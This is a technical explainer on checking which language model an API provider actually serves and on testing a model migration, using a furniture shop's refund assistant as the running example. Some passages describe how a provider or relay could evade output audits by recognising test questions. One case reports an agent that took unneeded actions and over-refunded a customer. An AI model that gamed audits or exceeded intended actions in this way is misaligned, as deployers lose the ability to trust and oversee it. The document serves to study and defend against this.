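A flag means the relay's answers differ from the reference's by more than the test allows. Fang and colleagues recommend investigating when a flag appears, but warn against treating it as proof of which model is running or what the provider intended. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold under one name matches another model, but add that this doesn't establish the operator's intent.

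A mismatch can have several innocent explanations. The developer may have updated the model after the tester recorded its answers, or the relay may add its own instructions or a search tool. The relay may also switch to a backup model when the main one is overloaded, which is a substitution but not necessarily a secret one. The relay's operator may not know that the model was switched. Of the 17 services Zhang and colleagues found, 11 run on open-source software for pooling and reselling access, so a relay may have bought its access from another reseller that made the switch.

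Repeating the audit with new questions can show whether the difference persists. To find out which model ran and who chose it, an investigator would need the provider's logs or independent confirmation of where the requests went. But the shop can move its traffic elsewhere without proving fraud.

### When a fingerprint stops being useful

A tester has to collect a model's fingerprint from a source known to run that model. A deployer that buys a closed model directly from its developer can therefore use a fingerprint only to check whether the model has changed since the fingerprint was collected.

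Fingerprints also go out of date. A new version of a model needs a new fingerprint, and a model's answers sometimes change even when its name doesn't. In Fang and colleagues' retests, all 16 models still matched their records after seven weeks. After nine weeks, the share of mismatches for one large Qwen model had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%. About six months after the start, they retested 11 endpoints and found that GLM-5's rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A tester still using the old GLM-5 record could have wrongly flagged a relay that was passing on exactly what the developer was serving.

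Closely related models are hard to tell apart. LLMmap recognised Llama-3-70B only about 85% of the time, mostly because it confused the model with versions others had fine-tuned. Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting flagged none of nine endpoints that ran quantized copies. That is a problem for a deployer who has paid for full precision, though not for a tester who considers quantization legitimate.

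An operator who recognises audit questions can treat them differently from customers' questions, so a pass doesn't guarantee that customers get the same model.

A fingerprint doesn't measure quality, so a model can match its fingerprint and still perform much worse than it should. Gemini-2.5-flash matched on all three of Zhang and colleagues' relays, but answered only about 37% of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% on Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the genuine model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money.

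## Proofs of identity that need the provider's cooperation

Cai and colleagues tested how well checks on outputs work when the provider is trying not to get caught. In the later version of their paper, they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend secure hardware instead.

### Where tests on outputs fail

Cai and colleagues considered providers that might serve a quantized copy, send only some requests to a cheaper model, pass known test questions to the genuine model, or withhold details such as log probabilities and the temperature. Every method they tried had a weakness that a provider could exploit with one of these tactics.

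| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained to recognise a model's style | 49% to 52% accuracy at telling 8-bit copies from originals, no better than guessing |
| Asking the model about itself | Under 5% success on questions about its size or precision |
| Model Equality Testing | Almost no power when an 8-bit copy wrote a fifth of the answers |
| Benchmarks | An 8-bit Llama-3 70B scored 77.8% on a general-knowledge test, and the original 78.2% |
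| Log probabilities | The same model gave different values on different chips and software |

Benchmarks can reveal a swap for a much smaller model, since Llama-3 8B scored only 62.8% on the same test. But a provider that hides its temperature setting can blame the lower score on the temperature.

The classifier's failure may depend on the texts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that a simple classifier based on letter sequences, using the answers Gao and colleagues collected, separated 8-bit from 16-bit answers almost perfectly for Llama-3 70B, but did no better than chance for the 8B model.

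The conclusion about log probabilities is also too broad if it includes monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues detected very small changes by comparing an endpoint's log probabilities with earlier ones from the same endpoint. Stable differences between hosts don't affect that comparison, but they do affect a comparison between a host and the deployer's own copy of the model.

Detection results from 2026 look much better, including those for Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting and API-TAIL, but they depend on easier conditions. The substitutes were different models rather than quantized copies, which both methods mostly miss. The testers also had a trusted reference, and the provider didn't treat their questions specially. Bruckner argues that his questions are too ordinary for a provider to single out, but he repeatedly asks a fixed, published list, which a relay could look for. API-TAIL's ordinary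 prompts are harder to recognise, but the method needs the model's weights. So the newer tests are useful against a careless reseller, but Cai and colleagues' conclusion still holds for quantization and for a provider that studies the tests.

### What a cooperating provider can supply

| Mechanism | Provider supplies | Deployer checks | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A certificate signed by the chip | The signature, and the hashes of the code and weights | The machine started with this code and can load only these weights |
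| Cryptographic proof | A commitment to the weights, and a proof for each answer | The proof, on an ordinary computer | These weights produced this answer |
| Re-execution | The settings and random seed it used | A sample of answers, by running the model again | The model would give these answers, apart from rounding |

### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner can't read or alter while it runs. At start-up the chip computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if any of the software changes, and signs it. The model server reads the weights from disk only later, so the start-up hash doesn't cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts open-weight models in enclaves, describes a way to include them:

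1. Tinfoil splits the weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in groups until a single 32-byte hash remains. The extra hashes add about 0.8% to the file size.
2. It puts the final hash into the start-up settings, which the chip measures and signs.
3. Whenever the model server reads a block, the operating system checks it against the hashes and returns an error if it doesn't match.
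4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the final hash with one that anybody can compute from the public release.

Reading the weights from disk takes about 80% longer with these checks, but the model then runs at full speed. The largest model in Tinfoil's tests was Kimi K2, at 554 gigabytes.

The deployer must also confirm that its request reached the attested machine. Cohere's *verifying deployment* warns customers that the status display in its app does not prove what served a particular request. The guarantee comes from customer-side software, which checks that the certificate belongs to the encryption key in use, and from a certificate for each response.

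Hashes are less informative when the host serves a quantized copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports an attempt to rebuild quantized files from four public repositories using only what their publishers disclosed. In one common 4-bit format, none of the rebuilt files matched the published ones. After the researchers supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly. A host that attests to a quantized file therefore needs to publish the full quantization recipe for customers to trace the file back to the developer's release.

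#### Speed and security

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. On an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, Cai and colleagues measured 3% lower throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% lower with a single request. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% longer for a model with 7 billion parameters and 27% to 30% longer for one with 30 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 after tuning and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so the lower figure is probably close to the best case.

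The H100 also leaves the GPU's main memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), while the next generation encrypts both. The gap matters most for large models, which run on several GPUs at once. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* also points out that Nvidia's H100 documentation excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and the host has physical access to its own machines.

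Several companies sold attested inference in 2026, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). Miller also reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing something similar. Cohere, which sells closed models, added attested inference to its Model Vault service in September (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). These companies promote it mainly as a way to keep customers' data private.

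Security failures in November 2026 show how attestation can go wrong. Attackers breached a Phala server that was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the enclave through flaws in two pieces of software. The start-up hash can't detect such an attack, because the software that started was the approved version. In principle, an intruder could then change the model's answers while the certificate stayed valid. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

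### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip or the host. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the matrices *W* and *X* gives *Y*. A checker can pick a random row of numbers *r* and test whether

rY = (rW)X

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) discusses Freivalds' check, which tests whether a claimed matrix product *Y* is correct. A wrong *Y* is very unlikely to pass if the checker picks its random numbers from a large enough range. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking it takes about 50 million.

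The furniture shop doesn't have the weights *W*, so it can't use this directly. Instead, the provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then turns the model's calculations into equations over whole numbers and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main technique, the sumcheck protocol, which replaces a sum of 2ⁿ terms with *n* rounds of random questions, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms. In a zero-knowledge proof, the shop learns nothing about the weights except that they satisfy the equations.

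Proving has become much faster:

| System | Parameters in the model | Speed on one GPU | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable (August 2026) | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion | 110 tokens per second | 19 MB |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a free prototype. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), proving 1,000 tokens from this model previously took 14.3 hours, while FlashProve needs about nine seconds. The customer can check a proof in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

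Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. Proving every answer would be far too expensive for a customer-service assistant, but proving one in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to the GPU time. If a provider substituted another model for one request in ten, the deployer would have a 90% chance of catching the substitution with 22 proofs, provided that it chose which answers to check at random after receiving them.

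Both new systems are unfinished. Anthropic calls its work "intermediate progress" and doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. Attestable, a startup, labels its figures alpha results and limits inputs to 16,000 tokens. According to noze, Attestable hadn't named its proof system as of August, so outsiders couldn't assess its security.

Another way to save work is to prove only part of each answer's calculation. Lim and Yong split a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces, made the provider commit to the values at every boundary, and then proved five pieces, three of them chosen at random from a pool of 161. The proof took 21 minutes, but the run itself, converted to whole-number arithmetic, took about 14 hours with room for only eight tokens. If one piece in the pool were false, a single audit would catch it 1.9% of the time (3/161), and it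 would take 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of catching it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a sampled method that commits to a run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one. However, the provider has to reveal some of the weights with each proof, which a closed developer would probably refuse to do.

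#### What the commitment refers to

The proof may cover a slightly different model from the one the developer released. Lim and Yong had to convert a small Llama model to whole numbers, and the converted version chose the same next token as the original only 85% of the time.

A provider can also commit to a model with the advertised architecture and number of parameters but pick weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, an attack that Xia and colleagues cite. The proof is still valid because the committed weights did run. The shop can rule this out for an open-weight model by computing the commitment from the published weights, but for a closed model it has to trust whoever links the commitment to the model's name.

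### Running some answers again

Re-execution takes much less compute than a full proof, but a second run often gives different text. *DiFR* (2025) removes most of this variation by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed. Suppose the software picks "refund" when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.73, and "exchange" otherwise. If rounding on another chip moves the cutoff to 0.731, the two machines disagree on one draw in 1,000, compared with 30 in 1,000 if quantization moves it to 0.70. Over 300 such choices, the checker would expect 0.3 disagreements with an honest provider and nine with one running the quantized copy.

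In the *DiFR* experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). A second version of DiFR needs only two tokens, but the provider also has to send a compressed record of the model's internal values.

Someone who has the weights must do the second run. For a closed model, an auditor with access to the weights could do it, or the provider could do it inside an enclave. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an enclave recalculates answers at 32-bit precision and measures how far the served model's scores were from the recalculated ones. The tests cover swaps from 70 billion to 8 billion parameters and from 32 billion to 14 billion, as well as 8-bit quantization. They leave out swaps between mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, because the larger ones were too expensive to run.

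### Conformance tests for hosts of open models

Some developers publish tests that show whether other hosts run their models correctly. Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, started doing so after users reported odd benchmark scores. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these cases to wrong sampling settings, but it also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own endpoint and other hosts'.

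Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks whether a host's model calls tools (sends requests to other software) in the same cases as Moonshot's own endpoint, and whether the calls have a valid format. The first measure is an F1 score, which is twice the number of cases where both call a tool, divided by the number where the host does plus the number where Moonshot's endpoint does. Suppose Moonshot's endpoint looks up an order in 100 conversations and the host does so in 90, with 80 conversations in common. The host scores 160/190, or 84%, which is above Moonshot's threshold of 73%, even though it missed 20 lookups and made 10 that Moonshot's endpoint didn't.

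In the November 15, 2025 results, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's own endpoint and 1,703 on the host Fireworks. Every call had a valid format, so a format check alone would have missed the 13% difference in the number of calls.

The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier has six parts. It first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then tests image handling, long answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot publishes its own scores for comparison, such as 98.4% on a mathematics competition, but keeps the programming test private. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

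These tests suit a host that wants to find its own mistakes, and Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models for that purpose. A dishonest host could recognise the public questions. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests, although it cites a separate evaluation in which Andon Labs found better tool calling on the official endpoint.

### Why providers may hesitate

Attestation is useful only if somebody can inspect the software behind the hash. Cohere plans to publish its full serving software for that reason, but a developer that treats its software as a trade secret may not want to. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* says that enclaves also disable debugging tools. Without those tools, faults like the ones Anthropic had in 2025 would probably be harder to diagnose.

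Every security patch changes the hash. Miller reports that teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software from July 2026 on and had dozens to check by November. If the furniture shop accepted only reviewed versions, its assistant could stop working whenever the provider made an urgent repair, but if it accepted every new version, it would learn little from the check. Tinfoil records its hashes in a public log that nobody can rewrite, so customers can accept a patch at once and have an expert examine it later.

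### What a valid proof leaves open

An attested hash can show customers of a closed developer that the weights are the same as last month, but not what those weights are or how well they work. The weights didn't change during Anthropic's 2025 faults, so a hash of the weights alone would have given no warning. A hash of the serving software would have changed when the company updated it, but also with every harmless update.

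An outside evaluation can add information about a model's quality without exposing its weights. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running a benchmark inside an enclave and letting users verify that they are talking to the model that passed. Tinfoil (2026) describes a similar arrangement with Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, in which the auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and only the results leave the enclave. The shop could then confirm that its endpoint runs the audited model, but a general benchmark wouldn't include its refund cases.

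## Comparing the old and the new model on the deployer's own tasks

When the furniture shop switches models, it needs to check whether customers will still get the right refunds. The old model already does this well enough, so its results can be the standard for the new one.

A deployer usually starts by saving a set of real cases, running both models on them and comparing the results case by case. It then adapts the prompt to the new model, tests again, and lets a few customers use the new model before releasing it to everyone.

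### Saving the test cases

Each case should include everything the model would see: the customer's message, the order record, the shop's instructions and the date. Without the date, an order that was within a 30-day refund period when the customer wrote would fall outside it when the test is run a month later. Each case also needs a result the shop would accept, such as a $40 refund.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software company Tursio built such a set. Tursio's product turns plain-language questions about a company's data into database queries. The team took 110 questions from hundreds of production workloads and sorted them into three levels of difficulty. The hard questions leave part of the request unstated, and earlier models had trouble with many of them.

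The shop should save several of the old model's answers to each case while that model is still available. It should also set some cases aside and not look at them while it adapts the prompt.

### Negative flips

Suppose the shop runs both models on 200 cases and gets these results:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 172 | 8 |
| Old model fails | 12 | 8 |

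The new model passes slightly more cases than the old one, 184 (92%) against 180 (90%), but it fails eight that the old one passed, which are called negative flips. If most of these involve furniture that arrived damaged, the shop has a new problem with damaged furniture, and 12 improvements elsewhere don't make up for it.

Negative flips are common even when the average rises. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured them for switches from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test precise instruction-following. In July and August 2026, they sent every item to every model 50 times, changing only the model's name.

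An item counts as reliably worse only if its pass rate falls by at least 20 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. Xu and Wu tested significance with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the right and wrong answers so unevenly between two models. Because they tested hundreds of items, they tightened the usual 5% limit so that no more than about 5% of the flagged items should be false alarms. An item that falls from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 30 counts as reliably worse, but one that falls to 37 doesn't. To check the rule, they shuffled the model names on each item's 100 answers and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable change.

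| Items | Upgrade | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Knowledge | GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Knowledge | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
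| Mathematics | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Instructions | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| Instructions | GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Instructions | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. A company that looked only at the average would have accepted the new model in all six cases.

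The shop's own rate may well be lower. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because an item that every model always passes can't reveal a change. They rejected the benchmark MMLU-Pro because only two of the 30 questions they sampled were useful for this. Routine questions about parcels are probably more like the other 28. The study also covers only one developer's models.

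### Why single runs mislead

Suppose both models pass a certain case 90% of the time. One run of each will show a negative flip 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), so 200 such cases would produce about 18 negative flips with no change in quality.

Xu and Wu picked one answer at random for each item and model to see what a single run would have shown. Across the nine comparisons they got 175 negative flips, but only 87 were on items that were reliably worse over 50 runs. The single runs missed the other 115 of the 202 reliably worse items.

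Running 200 cases fifty times on each of two models produces 20,000 answers. The shop could instead run each case five times per model, which produces 2,000, and look closely at cases that go from at least four passes with the old model to at most one with the new. A case that both models pass 90% of the time would do this by chance about once in 2,400 comparisons. A case that both pass half the time would do it in 3.5% of comparisons, so the shop should rerun the flagged cases before drawing conclusions.

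### Strict and loose scoring

On the instruction prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, which checks each answer as the model wrote it. Under loose scoring, which removes some surface formatting before making the same checks, Sol scored only 0.04 points lower. The counts also suggest that formatting caused the drop. Out of 15,000 answers, Sol gave 585 fewer correct ones than GPT-5.5 and 581 more that failed on format.

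The shop needs strict scoring when a program reads the answer, to catch faults like the formatting marks GPT-4 added in 2023, but loose scoring is closer to what matters when a customer reads it. A large gap between the two scores also suggests that a small change to the prompt or the shop's software would recover most of the loss.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The shop's software can check a refund amount automatically, but it can't check an explanation of the returns policy so easily. An AI judge, or grader, can score such answers but makes mistakes of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical screening tests in 1978. If the grader approves a share *p* of all answers, a share *a* of the right ones and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the true share of right answers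 is

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to grade a sample of the same answers as the grader. Suppose the shop's staff find 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the grader approves 90 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, so *a* is 0.90 and *b* is 0.30. If the grader then approves 84% of 1,000 new answers, the corrected pass rate is (0.84 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 90%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 100%. The interval is wide mostly because 100 right answers are too few to estimate *a* precisely.

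Comparing two models is more error-prone, because the grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than the other's. Suppose the new model is right only 85% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and the grader approves half of them along with 90% of the right ones. It approves 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 84% of the new model's answers, the same share as for the old model, which was right 90% of the time. If the shop had calibrated the grader only on the old model, it would conclude that the two are equally good.

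Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Both graders he tried were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. When he corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, Gemma came out 33 points behind with one grader and 22 with the other. Without the correction, Gemma was 12 or 13 points behind. Fiedler recommends that people grade a sample from each model separately, which doubles their work. Even then, his best method put Gemma's lead at about 14 points, far more than the actual 4.8.

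### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a full migration at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mostly to help call-centre staff while they talk to customers. The service ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was close to retirement. Eleven possible replacements had passed Verint's internal checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and cost.

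Casey and colleagues first needed a grader they could trust. Three people graded a sample of answers together without seeing the automatic grades, and the team then compared five automatic graders' results with theirs. Three of the five graders came from RAGAS, a widely used toolkit. The questions were Verint's own and a selection from HotpotQA, a public benchmark.

| Grader | Right answers approved, Verint's questions | Wrong answers approved, Verint's questions | Right answers approved, HotpotQA | Wrong answers approved, HotpotQA |
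|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verint's, using the full source texts | 90% | 38% | 88% | 10% |
| Verint's, using only a model answer | 86% | 50% | 85% | 30% |
| RAGAS correctness | 76% | 69% | 75% | 20% |
| RAGAS faithfulness | 88% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| RAGAS relevance | 81% | 81% | 67% | 40% |

On Verint's questions, the relevance grader approved wrong answers as often as right ones, so its scores didn't measure correctness. The grader that used the full source texts performed best on both sets, and Verint chose it. Its error rates are still uncertain. It caught all eight wrong answers in the HotpotQA sample, but with so few to test, the true share of wrong answers it would approve could plausibly be as high as 28%.

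Verint then eliminated candidates step by step:

| Model | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Rejected | Didn't keep to the required XML format |
| Nova Micro | Rejected | Less accurate on Verint's questions |
| Nova Lite, Gemma 3 27B | Rejected | No clear improvement on Claude 3 Haiku |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rejected | Median response of 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 |
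| Qwen3-32B with reasoning on | Rejected | Poor formatting in 7.5% of answers to Verint's questions |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nova Pro, Qwen3-235B | Passed, not chosen | More expensive, and in most cases available in fewer regions |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning off | Chosen as the main model | Cheap, fast and available in every region |
| Nova 2 Lite | Chosen for requests with files | Qwen3-32B can't process files |

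Verint's stated rule was to reject models that were measurably worse than the old one. But it rejected Nova Lite and Gemma because it couldn't show that they were better. That is a much stricter test, and it may have led Verint to reject a suitable model. Fixing an equivalence margin in advance would have settled which rule to apply.

The accuracy estimates are also hard to interpret. Casey and colleagues' method starts by assuming that each answer is as likely to be wrong as right, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. The grader approved 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers to Verint's questions, but the method estimated that only 60.8% were correct. With the same error rates, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives about 84%. The assumption also shrinks the differences between models, so the results are better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how much more accurate it is.

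Casey and colleagues also assume that the grader makes the same mistakes with every model, which was not true of Fiedler's graders. They consider this reasonable because the grader has trusted material to check answers against. This material probably reduces the risk, but they didn't test the assumption for each model.

### Adapting the prompt

A test result depends on the prompt as well as the model. Qwen3-32B at first broke Verint's required format much as the GPT-OSS models did, until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt. If Verint had not changed the prompt, it would have rejected Qwen3-32B, the model it ended up choosing.

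Tursio had a similar experience with a more demanding product, which makes 33 model calls for an average question. A fault in one call in 1,000 would therefore affect about 3% of questions. The company had written its prompts for GPT-4-32k, and they passed every test with that model, but 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview.

GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than GPT-4 did. When a user asked how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 often left out the implied sorting by date. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's software couldn't read. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with explicit rules, an exact output format and more examples, which expanded the instructions from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months, and the team says that with its test set and procedure,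 a migration now takes a couple of weeks.

So a comparison that used only the old prompts would have underrated GPT-4.1. But the team kept rewriting prompts until the tests passed, which almost guaranteed a perfect score on them. The shop should set some cases aside at the start and keep them out of the rewriting, because they would give a fairer estimate.

Automatic prompt rewriting did little for Verint. Casey and colleagues tried it on Nova 2 Lite with two tools:

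- Amazon's prompt optimizer raised estimated accuracy by 2.5 points on Verint's questions, which could be chance, and lowered it by 3.3 points on HotpotQA.
- MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and examples that raise a chosen score, produced two prompts that gained 8.0 and 6.6 points on Verint's questions. With these prompts the model also declined to answer at least three times as often. On HotpotQA, which supplied the tool's training questions, both prompts scored slightly lower than the original.

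Manually putting the key instructions in capital letters gave small gains on both sets, again within the margin of error. The prompt Verint had written for Claude 3 Haiku worked about as well as any of the replacements. It may have carried over better than Tursio's because Verint's product returns mostly prose, while Tursio's needs exact database terms.

According to Marshall, the document-storage company Box now tests each model together with the harness, the code that gives the model its instructions and tools.

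### When the model can act

If the assistant can issue refunds itself, the shop has to check the assistant's actions as well as its replies. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports a test of this kind on 711 business workflows in areas such as travel, airlines and logistics. Toloka, which sells AI evaluation, ran each workflow five times per model. A run passed only if it left the database in exactly the state an expert had specified.

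At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 passed 65.7% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol 62.0% and the related GPT-5.6 Terra 57.0%. But Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent benchmarks, and OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT-5.6* promises better agents "with minimal changes to the underlying harness". These results are compatible with the guide's claim, because a model can be better at agent tasks in general and still be worse at one company's procedures.

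Toloka found 123 cases in which GPT-5.5 passed at least four of five runs and a GPT-5.6 model passed at most one, and 30 cases of the reverse. In more than half of the 123, the newer model took an unnecessary extra action or wrote a wrong value. In one, the model correctly reasoned that a customer should get back $662 because a $35 fee was non-refundable, but then refunded $697, an error that a grader checking only its reasoning would have missed.

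Toloka collected the GPT-5.5 runs in April and May and the GPT-5.6 runs in July, so it can't rule out that a change in how OpenAI served the models explains part of the difference. The shop can avoid this by running both models in the same week. It should also test the settings it plans to use, because raising the reasoning effort from medium to "xhigh" improved Terra's result by 2.5 points but made almost no difference to Sol's.

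Agent runs are even harder to repeat than single answers, because the tools read data that has since changed and retries alter how often a step runs (*Chronicle*, 2026). *Chronicle* proposes recording every model and tool call, then replaying some from the record while the rest run again. This is useful for testing a repair to the shop's own code. But a new model may look up something the old one never did, and the record would have no answer to return. For a migration, the shop is better off with a test copy of its order database that it resets before each run.

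The shop can also test whether the assistant follows rules that should hold in every run, such as never refunding more than the customer paid. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends such rules as a starting point, but finds no complete framework yet for testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run.

### Shadow running

Customers will ask things that the saved cases don't cover. In shadow running, the shop sends a copy of live requests to the new model and records its answers, while customers see only the old model's. Snowflake's *Shadow traffic for gateways (Preview)* (2026) describes a service that does this for a chosen percentage of requests. Uber used the method for older kinds of machine learning, and its shadow runs usually lasted days or weeks, according to its *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models*.

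The shop has to block the new model's refund tool during a shadow run, or some customers will get two refunds. Shadow runs also work less well for long conversations, because the customer's next message responds to what the old model wrote.

### Releasing the new model in stages

In a canary release, the new model serves a small share of customers, and the company increases the share if nothing goes wrong. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose developers began with a shadow run, then used a small share of live traffic, and then expanded by region and language. Slack ran load tests and compared answers side by side before gradually moving its AI features from one Amazon service to another.

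A company can also run an A/B test, which assigns customers to the old or the new model and compares business results. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, ran one to compare how many problems GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 resolved and how satisfied customers were with each. OpenAI, which publishes the case as a success story, reports that the migration took only days.

How long a shop should limit a new model to a small share of traffic depends on how large an increase in errors it wants to detect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours. Suppose the shop has 2,000 conversations a day, and the old model gets 1.0% of them wrong while the new one gets 1.5% wrong. In two days at 5% of traffic, the new model would handle 200 conversations and make about three mistakes, and the old model would make about two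 on the same number. The shop couldn't distinguish that difference from chance. If the new model got 10% wrong, it would make about 20 mistakes, and the shop would notice.

For two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power. For failure rates of 1.0% and 1.5%, this gives

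n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

If the shop compares the 5% group with all its other customers, it needs only about 4,800 conversations with the new model, but at 100 a day that still takes 48 days. An even split would take about eight days but would expose half the customers to the new model.

These figures assume that the shop notices every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that automatic graders caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that carry out transactions for customers. If the shop's grader caught one failure in five, a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% would be measured as 0.2% to 0.3%, and each group would need about 39,000 cases to detect the difference. A grader that reports no failures sets no upper limit on the true rate, so people still have to check some conversations.

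### Going back to the old model

The shop should decide before the release what would make it go back to the old model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic triggers, such as an unusual pattern of tool calls. For the shop, one trigger could be a sudden rise in refunds per conversation.

Switching back to the old model means restoring its prompt too, because it may do badly with a prompt written for the new one. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends recording the whole configuration and restoring it as a unit. According to arc42's *Canary deployment*, sending traffic back to the old version is immediate, but anything the new version wrote to shared data remains. The shop would still have to find and correct any wrong refunds itself.

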